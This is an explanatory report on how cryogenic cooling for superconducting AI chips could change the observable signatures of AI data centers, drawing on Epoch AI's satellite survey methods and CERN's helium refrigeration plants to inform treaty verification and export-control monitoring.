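# Observable signatures of cryogenic facilities for superconducting AI computing

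## Why superconducting computers need cold, and what counts as a signature

Superconducting computers use circuits that carry current without electrical resistance. These circuits work only at a few degrees above absolute zero, so a large machine would need helium refrigeration that ordinary data centers lack. Several companies and research institutes hope to build AI hardware this way because the chips themselves would use far less electricity than graphics processing units (GPUs), which do most AI computing today. A large GPU site is hard to hide because it needs big buildings, a heavy power connection and equipment to remove heat. A move to superconducting chips might eliminate those signs, but it might also create new ones, such as helium plants, gas deliveries and orders to a small group of specialist suppliers.

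Governments have reasons to care which of these happens. A treaty that limited the largest AI training runs would need a way to check for undeclared sites. Export-control agencies want to know where restricted computing power ends up, and intelligence agencies want to estimate what a rival could train. Large-scale computing is harder to conceal than software because it takes land, power and machinery. Hardware that needed less of all three would weaken any check that relies on them, unless inspectors knew what else to look for.

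### Josephson junctions and superconducting digital logic

An ordinary chip represents a bit as a voltage. A transistor holds a wire at a high or low voltage, and much of the chip's electricity goes into sending those voltages along wires that have resistance. Superconducting wires avoid that loss. But imec, a Belgian research center for chip technology, explained in a 2024 overview of its superconducting program that zero resistance also means no voltage drop along the wire. The circuits therefore need another way to represent ones and zeros.

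The Josephson junction provides it. A junction consists of two layers of superconductor with a thin layer of non-superconducting material between them. Below a certain critical current, electricity crosses the barrier with no voltage at all. Above it, the junction switches and produces a tiny voltage pulse, which Mustafa and Köse (2026), in *Interfacing Superconductor and Semiconductor Digital Electronics*, put at about 1 millivolt high and 2 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) long. The voltage added up over the duration of the pulse always comes to the same quantity, the magnetic flux quantum:

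∫ V dt = Φ₀ ≈ 2.07 × 10⁻¹⁵ volt-seconds

Physical constants fix the size of the pulse, so it can carry a bit reliably. In single flux quantum (SFQ) logic, the best-known scheme, a pulse stands for 1 and no pulse stands for 0. imec describes another scheme in which a positive pulse stands for 1 and a negative pulse for 0. Superconducting digital logic is the general name for non-quantum computing with such circuits.

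Mustafa and Köse put the energy used by each switching event at about 10⁻¹⁹ joules, and the circuits can run at tens to hundreds of gigahertz, compared with a few gigahertz for conventional processors. One experimental 8-bit microprocessor in their survey can run at 57.2 GHz on 11.2 milliwatts. An 8-bit processor is very simple, though, and superconducting circuits are less dense than conventional ones. *A System Level Performance Evaluation for Superconducting Digital Systems* (Kundu, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2024) lists about 4 million junctions per square millimeter for imec's process, compared with about 170 million devices for a modern transistor process. The paper's proposed AI system keeps its main memory in conventional chips at 77 K (kelvins, or degrees above absolute zero), beside logic at 4 K. A site built this way would have to maintain both temperatures.

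Most superconducting digital chips need to be cooled to about 4 K because they use niobium, which loses its electrical resistance only below 9.2 K. The circuits have to run well below that temperature because the current niobium can carry without resistance falls as it warms toward 9.2 K. Holmes and Van Sciver (2021), in *Refrigeration Systems for Quantum, Cryogenic Computing*, expect large machines to run between 2 and 5 K. Helium boils at 4.2 K at atmospheric pressure, and according to *Cryostat Design* (2015), a lecture for accelerator engineers, it is the only fluid suitable for operating superconducting devices below 10 K.

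Present designs that use newer materials still depend on helium. imec has replaced niobium with niobium titanium nitride, mainly because the compound tolerates the heat of standard chip manufacturing. Wires made from it superconduct up to 14 K, but Kundu and colleagues still place the logic at 4 K. Flaherty reports in *Snowcap raises $23m for super cooled computing* that Snowcap Compute, a California startup whose founders include former imec researchers, plans to run its chips at 4.5 K. Other superconductors work at much higher temperatures, but Holmes and Van Sciver point out that manufacturers have struggled to make large numbers of uniform junctions from them, and that the stronger thermal noise would increase the energy needed for each switch.

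### Superconducting quantum computers

Many quantum computers also use Josephson junctions, so they are easy to confuse with superconducting AI computers. A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can hold combinations of 0 and 1, and superconducting qubits typically need temperatures below 0.1 K. *Status and Outlook of Cryogenic Cooling for Compute* (Joshi, 2025), a presentation for the US defense research agency DARPA, shows a quantum machine with parts at 293 K, 4 K and 0.01 K, with the qubits in the coldest part.

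Reaching 0.01 K requires a dilution refrigerator, which uses a mixture of ordinary helium and helium-3, a rare isotope. Holmes and Van Sciver name the scarcity and cost of helium-3 as an obstacle to larger machines. These refrigerators remove very little heat. Joshi cites Colossus, a platform at the US accelerator laboratory Fermilab, where each of ten dilution units would remove 30 to 50 millionths of a watt. Superconducting digital logic at 4 K needs no helium-3, so a large order for the isotope would suggest quantum computing or some other work at very low temperatures.

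The reverse inference is weaker, because a big 4 K refrigerator could serve either technology. Quantum machines need a 4 K stage to reach lower temperatures, and Holmes and Van Sciver suggest that designers link future dilution refrigerators to commercial plants with more than 100 watts of cooling at 4 K. Some other quantum computing approaches, including those that count single photons with superconducting detectors, run entirely between 1 and 10 K. The two technologies can also use similar chips. In *Single Flux Quantum Circuit Operation at Millikelvin Temperatures*, Walter, Weis and colleagues (2025) tested superconducting digital circuits from 4 K down to 0.01 K as controllers for qubits.

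### What it costs to remove a watt of heat

A refrigerator takes heat Q from something cold, uses electrical power P, and releases heat somewhere warm. Energy conservation means that the heat released is Q + P. The second law of thermodynamics adds a condition on entropy, which for a steady flow of heat is the heat divided by the temperature at which it flows. The entropy that leaves at the warm end must be at least as large as the entropy that enters at the cold end:

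(Q + P) / T_hot ≥ Q / T_cold

which rearranges to

P / Q ≥ (T_hot − T_cold) / T_cold

With a room at 300 K and chips at 4.5 K, even a perfect refrigerator would use (300 − 4.5) / 4.5, or about 66, watts of electricity for every watt of heat it removed. This minimum, called the Carnot limit, rises steeply as the cold end gets colder. Alekseev (2015), in *Basics of Low-temperature Refrigeration*, calculates that a 300-watt load at 4.5 K needs at least 19.2 kilowatts of electricity in a room at 293 K. At 1.8 K, the same formula gives 48.5 kilowatts.

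The ratio P / Q for an actual machine is its specific power, the watts supplied per watt of cooling (W/W). Most refrigeration engineers use the inverse, the coefficient of performance, but *Basic Thermodynamics* (2015) notes that this number becomes tiny near absolute zero, which is why cryogenics engineers use specific power.

Real machines need several times the minimum because the Carnot limit assumes that every step is reversible. Heat would have to pass between gas streams at almost the same temperature, but it flows at a useful rate only across a noticeable temperature difference. Compressors and turbines have friction. The final step in a typical helium refrigerator, in which cold gas passes through a valve and partly liquefies, is also inherently irreversible. *Fundamental of cryogenics (for superconducting RF technology)* (2013) gives the efficiency of real machines as 25 to 30 percent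 of the Carnot limit at 4.2 K. The plants at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, reached 28 percent, according to *Cryogenics and the use of superfluid helium in high-energy particle accelerators (1980-2000)* (2026). Alekseev's example of a good refrigerator uses 75 kilowatts of electricity to remove 300 watts of heat at 4.5 K, which is 250 W/W.

Only large equipment reaches that efficiency. A cryoplant is an industrial helium refrigerator with separate room-temperature compressors, gas storage, and a cold box, the vacuum-insulated vessel in which the helium cools and liquefies. It supplies from hundreds of watts to many kilowatts of cooling near 4.5 K. A cryocooler is a small self-contained refrigerator that typically supplies a few watts or less at 4 K. Holmes and Van Sciver surveyed the market in 2021 and found few machines between the two, at around 10 watts. The table compares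 their figures for real machines with the Carnot minimum from a 300 K room.

| Machine | Cold temperature | Carnot minimum (W/W) | Real machines (W/W) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large cryoplant | 4.4 K | 67 | 250 at best |
| Small cryocooler | 4.2 K | 70 | about 5,000 |
| Refrigerator for qubits | 0.02 K | 15,000 | about 1 billion |

The difference between the first two rows matters for concealment. Suppose a computer gives off 1 kilowatt at about 4 K. One cryoplant could remove that heat with about 250 kilowatts of electricity, but it would need a compressor hall and gas tanks. Cryocoolers of 2 watts each would fit inside an ordinary building, but the operator would need 500 of them. At 5,000 W/W, they would draw 5 megawatts, twenty times as much power as the cryoplant, and release twenty times as much heat.

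### Where the electricity goes

All the electricity that a computing site uses in steady operation ends up as heat at ordinary temperatures, because computers do no lasting mechanical work and store no energy from one day to the next. For each watt that superconducting chips dissipate at 4.5 K, a cryoplant at 250 W/W uses another 250 watts, and all 251 watts leave through the warm end of the refrigerator. Alekseev notes that large helium plants reject this heat into cooling water, while small laboratory machines usually reject it into the air. An overhead infrared camera would detect warm water or warm air, as at any other data center, and the amount of heat would depend on the site's total electricity use. It would not detect a cold spot, because the cold parts sit inside insulated vessels.

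Superconducting chips therefore reduce a site's heat only if they save more power than the refrigerator uses. At 250 W/W, they must do the same work as the GPUs on less than 1/251 of the power. Some circuits meet this requirement, but others may not. *Considerations for neuromorphic supercomputing in semiconducting and superconducting optoelectronic hardware* (Primavera and Shainline, 2021) compares two ways of receiving light signals between artificial neurons, assuming a cautious 1,000 W/W for cooling. The superconducting receiver needed about a thousandth as much light as the other, but the power used for refrigeration offset nearly all of that advantage.

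Snowcap expects its chips to deliver about 25 times the performance per watt of today's best chips, cooling included, according to Reuters' *Snowcap Compute raises $23 million for superconducting AI chips*. If so, a superconducting site would give off much less heat than a GPU site of equal performance. But Snowcap's chief executive, Michael Lafferty, told Reuters that "performance sells," and an owner could keep the same power connection and do about 25 times the computing instead of building a smaller site.

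### Signature, detection and identification

A signature is anything about a facility that an outsider can observe. Detection means noticing that a facility of possible interest exists, and identification means establishing what it is, in this case a superconducting AI site. Either can be easy when the other is hard. A cryoplant may be easy to see from orbit but belong to a look-alike, a facility with similar signatures and a different purpose, such as an accelerator laboratory. A superconducting computer in an office block might be easy for a visitor to identify but never attract a visit.

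Satellites can detect some signatures. Their images can show buildings, cooling towers and, at a site with a cryoplant, helium tanks. Infrared images show heat. Substations and transmission lines indicate the power supply, though utility records can reveal it earlier. Compressors and fans are noisy, but learning anything from the sound requires a person or microphone near the fence.

A facility's coolant deliveries depend heavily on whether it recirculates the coolant. Joshi's presentation contains a rough estimate that a nitrogen-cooled data center doing the work of a conventional 5-megawatt one would consume about 18 million kilograms of nitrogen a year, or close to 50 tonnes a day, if it let the nitrogen boil away. That much tanker traffic would be hard to miss. A helium cryoplant recirculates its gas, so after the first fill it only needs to replace what escapes, and its deliveries could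 be far less frequent.

Purchases and permits leave records. Few firms make large helium refrigerators, and the supplier's government may be able to see an order for one long before construction starts. The chips could be less distinctive, since Snowcap says existing factories can make them on standard 300-millimeter wafers (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Permits for construction, noise, water use or pressurized gas storage can describe a site in detail, but only where the authorities require them and let outsiders read them. A state that wanted to hide a facility could withhold these permits.

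### What exists in December 2026

Nobody has publicly reported a superconducting AI data center, and the hardware for one is at an early stage. Superconducting digital logic has some established uses. Mustafa and Köse mention a commercial digital radio receiver from the US firm HYPRES, along with the experimental microprocessors. For AI, the closest thing to a product is Snowcap's planned chip. In June 2025 the company told Reuters that it planned a first, basic chip by the end of 2026 and full systems later, and Flaherty reported that it would make test chips with customers at about the same time. By early December 2026 no news report had confirmed that the first chip existed, though the deadline was still a few weeks away.

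In the most recent announcement, on December 1, 2026, the US company Great Sky said it would develop proof-of-concept superconducting AI chips with imec (Photonics Online, *Great Sky Partners With imec To Develop Next-Generation Superconducting AI Chips*). Great Sky's founder, Jeffrey Shainline, co-authored the comparison of light receivers. The chips implement analog neural networks that communicate by single photons, rather than digital logic, but they also need cryogenic cooling. No superconducting AI computing site has been finished, so evidence about the signatures of such a site has to come from facilities that share some of its parts, starting with the GPU data centers it would replace.

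## Epoch AI's satellite survey: how ordinary AI data centers are recognized

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, publishes a map of the world's largest AI data centers, with estimates of each site's power and computing capacity. Most of its evidence is public: satellite images, permits, company statements and news reports. The map roughly shows what outsiders can learn about a large GPU site, although intelligence agencies can probably learn more. By the end of November 2026, Epoch AI had covered 99 sites with a combined 15.7 gigawatts (GW) of IT power (the electricity available to the computing equipment). Cooling and other overheads brought the total to 20.4 GW, almost twice New York City's peak demand. The largest site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee (unrelated to the Fermilab refrigerator), had 1,246 megawatts (MW) of IT power.

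### Finding a site

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its researchers often find candidate sites through company announcements, news reports, other databases and social media posts. For example, they first learned of Amazon data centers in Mississippi from a New York Times report. After reading that some were in Madison County, they searched satellite images of the county, noticed a large area of freshly cleared land, and matched the buildings there to those at an Amazon data center they already knew in Indiana. They also find sites by accident. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in New Albany, Ohio, they came across Amazon and Microsoft sites in the same business park.

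Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellite have pixels 10 meters across, which is enough to show land clearing and new roofs. Commercial images with pixels of 30 centimeters or less can show individual fans. At that level of detail, Epoch AI looks for a combination of features that warehouses and factories usually lack:

- **Cooling equipment** around the building or on its roof, usually rectangular units with fans on top.
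- **Backup generators**, normally diesel, in rows beside the building. They have no fans on top, and their exhaust stacks are sometimes visible.
- **A substation**, which in the United States looks like a gray slab covered with boxes and cables. In China and some other countries it is often inside a building, but the cables leading out of it are still visible.

These features all exist because the site uses so much electricity. The substation delivers the power, the generators replace it during an outage, and the cooling equipment removes the resulting heat. None of them depends on what the computers are calculating. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) consider it unlikely that satellite images can distinguish AI data centers from other data centers.

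Permits can provide some of the missing detail. Diesel generators pollute the air, so US operators normally need an air quality permit, and the application gives the number of generators and the capacity of each. It may also include blueprints, an address and the owner's name. Backup capacity often matches the site's peak demand, but Epoch AI warns that the largest AI sites increasingly install less backup than that. Many local governments put these documents online, but others do not, and practice varies even more between countries.

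### From fans to megawatts

In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI researcher Jean-Stanislas Denain called cooling "a very useful clue" to power consumption. All the electricity a site uses ends up as heat, so its cooling capacity limits how much it can use.

The researchers count the cooling units in an image and measure their floor area and the number and diameter of their fans. They then estimate how much heat each unit can remove, using statistical relationships that they fitted to the specifications of hundreds of commercial products. Two formulas turn the result into power:

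IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from sources other than the computers, such as power supplies and lighting. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of a facility's total power to its IT power. Unless it has better evidence, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else.

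A Google data center in Omaha, Nebraska, provided a test. One building there has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and the model gave a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit document listed the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute. By the industry's standard conversion, 3 gallons per minute correspond to one "cooling tower ton," or 4,396 watts of heat removal:

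144,480 / 3 × 4,396 W ≈ 211.7 MW

The two figures differ by less than 1 percent, but both are for cooling capacity, so the match does not confirm that IT power can be inferred from cooling. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists only 79 MW of IT power for each building. Google may have installed far more cooling than the computers need, and an observer who inferred their power from the towers' cooling capacity alone would have overestimated it by more than a factor of two.

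Epoch AI says that a cooling unit's true capacity could be from half to twice the model's estimate, depending on how the operator runs it, but the errors it has found so far are smaller. In the two cases where it learned the true cooling capacity, its estimates were almost exact. Where it had another reference value, such as an estimate from the number of chips, the model's results were between 77 and 118 percent of that value. Epoch AI expects 80 percent of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. These figures could be somewhat optimistic, because it first found larger errors and then adjusted the model to fit the reference data.

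Misidentifying equipment can cause a much bigger error. At Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, the researchers applied their model for evaporative cooling towers and got an unrealistic estimate of 1.5 GW. They later learned that the units were air-cooled condensers. They could tell the estimate was wrong because they already knew roughly how much power a building of that size could use. Someone looking at an unfamiliar kind of cooling plant might not know what range to expect.

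### From megawatts to computing performance

Satellites cannot see chips through a roof. If Epoch AI does not know which chips a site contains, it estimates when each building began operating, checks which chips the owner was buying a few months earlier, and assumes that those chips fill the building. It then calculates:

Number of chips = IT power / (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

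Performance = number of chips × operations per second per chip

One overhead covers the other parts of each server, such as ordinary processors and memory, and the other covers the remaining computing equipment in the building. For servers without Nvidia chips, Epoch AI combines them into a single factor of 1.74. It expresses the final result in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 GPUs that would match the site's performance. One H100 counts as 1.979 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations per second.

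Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, applied the whole method to a campus in Inner Mongolia. Its three zones have nearly identical three-story buildings, but those in the north zone have far fewer cooling towers. Modern AI servers tend to use more than ten times as much power as the industry average in the same space, so Cottier and Bye concluded that the north zone's buildings were unlikely to contain powerful AI chips and left that zone out.

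The cooling model gave 286 MW of IT power for the four remaining buildings. Only about 76 percent of the racks in the area are reportedly occupied, and one building had not opened, so Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that 170 MW was in use. Cottier and Bye inferred from Huawei's sales that the site was running about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910B chips, equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

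The choice of chip has a large effect on computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* describes a site in Hebei province with almost exactly the same IT power as Horinger but less than half the computing capacity, because Epoch AI assumes the site uses Nvidia's H20 chips. The table adds the Omaha site, Colossus 2 and a campus in Inner Mongolia from Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*. The last column divides each site's computing capacity by its IT power.

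| Site | Chips, as estimated by Epoch AI | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba Zhangbei | Nvidia H20 | 169 | 32,000 | 190 |
| Huawei Horinger | Huawei Ascend 910C and 910B | 170 | 81,000 | 480 |
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab | Huawei Ascend 910C | 221 | 123,000 | 560 |
| Google Omaha | Google TPU v5e, v5p, v6e and v7 | 237 | 199,000 | 840 |
| Colossus 2 | Mainly Nvidia GPUs | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1,180 |

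A megawatt at Colossus 2 thus provides about six times as much computing as a megawatt at Zhangbei. Computing per megawatt can also change quickly within one campus. Epoch AI assigns 79 MW to each of the five buildings it expects at Omaha, but it credits the first, which opened in 2024, with 40,000 H100-equivalents and the third, from mid-2026, with 111,000. It forecasts about 400,000 for the fifth, in 2028. The tenfold increase comes from newer chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that performance per watt across leading AI supercomputers grew by a factor of 1.34 a year between 2019 and 2025. An observer therefore needs up-to-date information about chips even when the power estimate is good.

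### What the survey misses

On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its map covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. Coverage had been 15 percent in November 2025, and *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reported about 27 percent in July 2026.

The 46 percent compares the capacity on Epoch AI's map with an estimate of all the AI chips sold. It does not measure the chance of finding a hidden data center. Epoch AI mostly looks for the largest sites and leaves out most of those that opened before 2024, so some of the missing capacity is at sites it has not looked for. Many of the sites it did find had been announced by their owners. If a computer used chips that were missing from the sales data, it would not be counted in the total, and failing to find it would not lower the coverage figure.

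Epoch AI acknowledges a gap in its coverage below about 100 MW, where many smaller data centers could add up to a significant amount of computing. Some large data centers also lack the usual signs. The standard Amazon Web Services building has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips, Amazon's own AI processors. Epoch AI's cooling model does not cover these buildings. The institute expects the design to become less practical as AI hardware uses more power in the same space.

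*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes how data centers become harder to recognize as they get smaller. A 10 MW site, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, can fit into a building of about 2,000 square meters but needs large chillers or an array of cooling towers. That is unusual for a building of this size, since only 3 percent of US commercial buildings up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones. A 1 MW site can use air-cooled chillers like those at a hospital or supermarket, and a 0.1 MW site fits in a 12-meter shipping container with ordinary air conditioning. The paper concludes that satellites can reliably detect data centers above 10 MW. The evidence for that limit is thin. It comes from a single image classifier by Joshua Clymer, which found every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below it.

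Electricity records have a similar weakness. Data centers draw nearly constant power day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. A utility would notice a constant 10 MW load, but cryptocurrency mines, chip factories and paper mills can have the same pattern. At 0.1 MW, the load would not stand out among those of millions of ordinary commercial customers.

Deliberate concealment would make data centers harder to recognize. Baker and colleagues recommend in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) combining satellite images with inspections of suspicious sites and information from suppliers of specialized data center equipment. They expect underwater sites, and others with strong secrecy measures, to be difficult to find. Supplier records might be more useful for finding a superconducting site, which could need equipment that few other buyers want.

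### Ajman and Memphis

Satellite images are more useful once the observer knows a site's location. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a US policy research organization, studied two known sites in *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. The author had also worked on Epoch AI's image analysis, so the study is not a fully independent check of Epoch AI's method.

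One site was a planned 100 MW data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. The developer, Khazna, announced the project on October 15, 2024. An image from May of that year shows two fenced construction yards, but nothing in it indicates what Khazna was going to build. In April 2025, Khazna said the steel structures were complete. An image taken 18 days before the press release shows unfinished foundations, and the steelwork appears to have been nearing completion only in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures," but its schedule also slipped. It first promised that the data center would be operating by the third quarter of 2025 and later moved the end of the first phase to December 2026. The images were a better guide to progress than the company's statements, but the announcement identified the site as a data center.

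The FAS study estimated the capacity of a substation at xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis from the substation's size. The local utility had published the capacity of a planned substation as 150 MW. A third substation looked about the same size, which suggested that it could also supply about 150 MW, and the utility's later announcement of another 150 MW supported this estimate. Epoch AI's cooling calculations for the site gave a range of 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published capacity of 300 MW.

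Images can also reveal changes that an operator has not announced. Aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at the Memphis site in the spring of 2025. A satellite image from October showed 12, within the limit of 15 that authorities had approved in July.

FAS considers ordinary satellite images poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch, because the buildings can be too generic to recognize and nearby power equipment may serve other users. A clear view of a superconducting site's equipment might therefore not help until other evidence had drawn attention to the location.

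### What heat images add

A finished building may still be empty, but ordinary satellite images sometimes show whether it is operating. At Horinger, Epoch AI noticed colored ghost images of the fan blades, which indicate that the fans were turning, and water vapor above some of the cooling towers. At Zhangbei, snow had settled in the fan openings of several chillers, where warm air would have melted it if the chillers had been running.

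Thermal cameras measure the heat directly. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a data center could stand out because its temperature stays in a narrow range all day. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones, which can help show when a site starts operating and what kind of cooling it has. The drone has to fly near the site, however.

In December 2025, SatVu, a British company that sells thermal satellite images, released a 3.5-meter-resolution image that it said showed which parts of a US data center were active and which were dormant (SatVu, 2025). The site was a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, rather than an AI data center. SatVu described the image as "near-real-time," but Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* reported that it came from HotSat-1, a satellite whose camera had already failed. ESA's *About HotSat-1* gives the satellite's working life as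 June to December 2023, so the image was about two years old at release.

SatVu launched a replacement, HotSat-2, in March 2026. The imagery marketplace UP42 lists HotSat-2 images at the same resolution and displays one of a data center in Abilene, Texas. In *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026), SatVu tells investors it can detect a data center starting up days or weeks before it is publicly announced. SatVu supports this sales claim with the Rockdale image, not with error rates or a comparison against metered electricity use. A satellite could plausibly distinguish a row of hot chillers from a row of cold ones, but measuring a site's power would be much harder. At 3.5 meters per pixel, each of the large fans at Omaha would be less than two pixels wide, so an analyst would still need sharper ordinary images to count the fans and identify the equipment.

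A superconducting site would also show up in heat images, but only as another warm building.

### Which steps depend on power and which on the chips

The substation, generators, cooling equipment and heat all depend on how much electricity a site uses, so an observer could use them to detect any computer that draws enough power, whatever chips it contains. They would become less useful if superconducting chips reduced the power needed. Cottier and Bye had good reason to exclude Horinger's north zone for its lack of cooling, given what is known about current AI chips, but the same reasoning could lead an analyst to dismiss a building full of efficient superconducting chips.

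The estimate of IT power also depends on the cooling technology. Epoch AI assumes that computers produce most of a site's heat, with a peak PUE of 1.2 or 1.4. But a cryoplant might use 250 watts to remove each watt of heat at 4.5 K. If a site with such a plant released 10 MW of heat and did all its computing at 4.5 K, the chips would account for only about 40 kW and the refrigerator for nearly all the rest. A real system would also have warmer components, such as memory at 77 K, so the imbalance would be smaller, but Epoch AI's standard overheads would still be badly wrong.

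The last step, estimating performance from IT power, depends entirely on the chips. Epoch AI can do this for GPUs because manufacturers publish specifications and Epoch AI can track sales. An analyst has no equivalent records for a superconducting AI computer, and using GPU figures could make a powerful site look minor. To avoid that mistake, the analyst would first need some sign that the site was cooling its computers to about 4 K.

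## CERN's helium plants: what large-scale cooling to 4.5 K looks like

A superconducting computer that gave off kilowatts of heat at 4 K would probably need a cryoplant. Some of the largest ever built are at CERN, where they cool the magnets of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a particle accelerator in a 27-kilometer ring tunnel near Geneva. CERN has published the dimensions, power use and helium losses of these plants, so they are a good guide to what an observer might find at another site with large-scale helium cooling.

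### Around the helium loop

The plants work on the same principle as a kitchen refrigerator. They compress helium gas, which makes it hot, and remove the heat. The gas then expands and becomes colder than it was before compression. The helium stays in a closed loop.

The loop starts in a building full of compressors. Each LHC plant has five, which together compress 1.6 kilograms of helium per second from 1 bar, roughly atmospheric pressure, to 19 bar (Bradu, *Cryogenics*). They are screw compressors, which trap the gas between interlocking rotors and squeeze it into a smaller space. Oil seals the gaps between the rotors and absorbs much of the heat, but the helium still comes out hot. In a smaller plant for one of the LHC's particle detectors, helium leaves the compressors at more than 80 °C, and water-cooled heat exchangers bring it down to about 30 °C (Perinic, Caillaud and colleagues,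 *The Helium Cryogenic Plant for the CMS Superconducting Magnet*, 2001).

The helium now contains oil, which would freeze and block the colder parts of the plant. The detector's plant passes the gas through three filters that merge the oil mist into drops, and then through charcoal, which should leave less than 10 parts of oil per billion by weight. Water and air would also freeze. In *Specification of Four New Large 4.5 K Helium Refrigerators for the LHC*, Claudet, Gayet and Wagner (1999) planned dryers for the water and, inside the cold box, beds of absorbent material that trap air at 70 to 80 K and hydrogen and neon at about 20 K.

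The cold box does the main cooling. CERN Courier's *The challenge of keeping cool* (2013) puts its weight at 60 tonnes. Inside it, heat exchangers transfer heat from the incoming helium to colder helium returning from the magnets. Some of the incoming helium also expands through turbines that spin at up to 140,000 revolutions per minute. The gas cools because it loses energy turning them. Bradu counts ten heat exchangers and ten turbines in each plant.

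The cold box sends out helium at about 4.6 K and 3 bar, a pressure at which it cannot boil. A vacuum-insulated transfer line carries the helium to the magnets, where a valve lowers the pressure and part of it turns into liquid. The liquid absorbs heat as it boils. The gas then returns to the cold box, cools the helium flowing the other way, and reaches the compressors close to room temperature.

### Point 1.8 in numbers

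Eight such plants serve the LHC from five surface sites. One of the sites is Point 1.8, which has a single plant. CERN's *P18* gives the main figures:

| Equipment at Point 1.8 | Size |
|---|---|
| Refrigerator for 4.5 K | 18 kW of cooling, using 4.5 MW of electricity |
| Additional unit for 1.8 K | 2.4 kW of cooling, using 0.4 MW of electricity |
| Helium gas storage | 3,000 m³ at 2 MPa (20 bar) |
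| Liquid helium storage | 240 m³ |
| Liquid nitrogen storage | 100 m³ |

The first row gives the specific power:

4,500 kW / 18 kW = 250 W/W

The Carnot minimum is about 66 W/W, so the refrigerator reaches about 26 percent of the Carnot limit. Claudet's *LHC Cryogenics design and operation* gives a slightly better figure of 230 W/W, based on an input of 4.2 MW. It also notes that a plant's efficiency relative to the Carnot limit hardly depends on its temperature.

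CERN's purchasing method also encouraged efficiency. According to Claudet, Gayet and Wagner, CERN compared bids for four of the plants by adding ten years of electricity costs to the purchase price. It received only two offers and split the order between Linde Kryotechnik of Switzerland and Air Liquide of France. A buyer who cared less about running costs might accept a plant that used more electricity and released more heat.

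The 18 kW figure combines cooling loads at several temperatures. Engineers convert each load into the amount of cooling at 4.5 K that would need the same minimum work. Each plant can remove 33 kW from heat shields at 50 to 75 K, but this counts as only about 2 kW at 4.5 K. The same conversion would apply to a computer with logic at 4 K and memory at 77 K. By Claudet's Carnot figures, the minimum work to remove a watt at 77 K is less than a twentieth of that at 4.5 K.

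The gas storage is probably the most distinctive part of the site. In 2024 CERN installed four new helium tanks elsewhere on the ring, each a white cylinder 28 meters long and 3.5 meters in diameter. Each holds 250 m³ of gas at 20 bar, or about 800 kilograms of helium, according to CERN's *HiLumi News*. Point 1.8 has as much gas storage as twelve of these tanks. In a commercial satellite image with 30-centimeter pixels, one tank would be more than 90 pixels long and about 12 wide. In a free Sentinel-2 image with 10-meter pixels, it would be less than three pixels long and about a third of a pixel wide.

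Long white cylinders can also hold propane or other industrial gases, so the tanks alone would not prove that a site used helium. An operator could also use fewer gas tanks by storing more helium as a liquid. At Point 1.8, the 240 m³ of liquid storage can hold about 30 tonnes of helium, while the 3,000 m³ of gas storage holds about 10 tonnes. A plant would probably still need some gas tanks to control the pressure in its compressors and to hold helium during shutdowns.

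### The whole system and its electricity use

Together the eight plants provide the equivalent of 144 kW of cooling at 4.5 K. *Cryogenic system* (2008), a chapter of the LHC's technical description, calls this the world's most powerful helium refrigeration system. If all eight used as much electricity as Point 1.8, the total would be:

8 × (4.5 MW + 0.4 MW) ≈ 39 MW

This agrees with Claudet's figure of 40 MW for the installed electrical power. During the LHC's first years, CERN could turn some of the plants off and used about 25 MW. *First results of the cryogenics operation from the LHC physics Run 3* (Delprat, Bradu and colleagues, 2024) reports 36 MW when the accelerator is running at full intensity and 26 MW in an economy mode. In that mode, half of the 4.5 K refrigerators cool only the heat shields, to about 50 K, but each of these still draws about 2.5 MW. Refrigeration used 271 GWh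 in 2022, about half of the accelerator's electricity.

This is a modest amount of power by the standards of AI data centers. All the LHC's cryoplants together need less than a quarter of the IT power that Epoch AI estimates for Huawei's Horinger site, and they are spread over five locations. Point 1.8's cryogenic equipment needs only about 5 MW, half the level above which Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably detect data centers. An observer who looked only for heavy power use could easily overlook a site with one such plant, despite the unusual tanks outside.

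### What is visible from where

The site's equipment differs greatly in how easily an outsider could observe it. The table assumes a finished plant with a layout like CERN's.

| Equipment | Where an outsider could notice it | Usual at a GPU data center? |
|---|---|---|
| Helium gas tanks | From above | No |
| Liquid helium and nitrogen vessels | From above, if they are outdoors | No |
| Cooling towers | From above | Yes |
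| Substation | From above, if it is outdoors | Yes |
| Compressors | From above only as a roof; possibly by sound at the fence | No, but the building looks ordinary |
| Helium and nitrogen deliveries | From the fence or the road | No |
| Oil removal, cold box and turbines | Only from inside | No |
| Transfer lines to the load | Only from inside | No |

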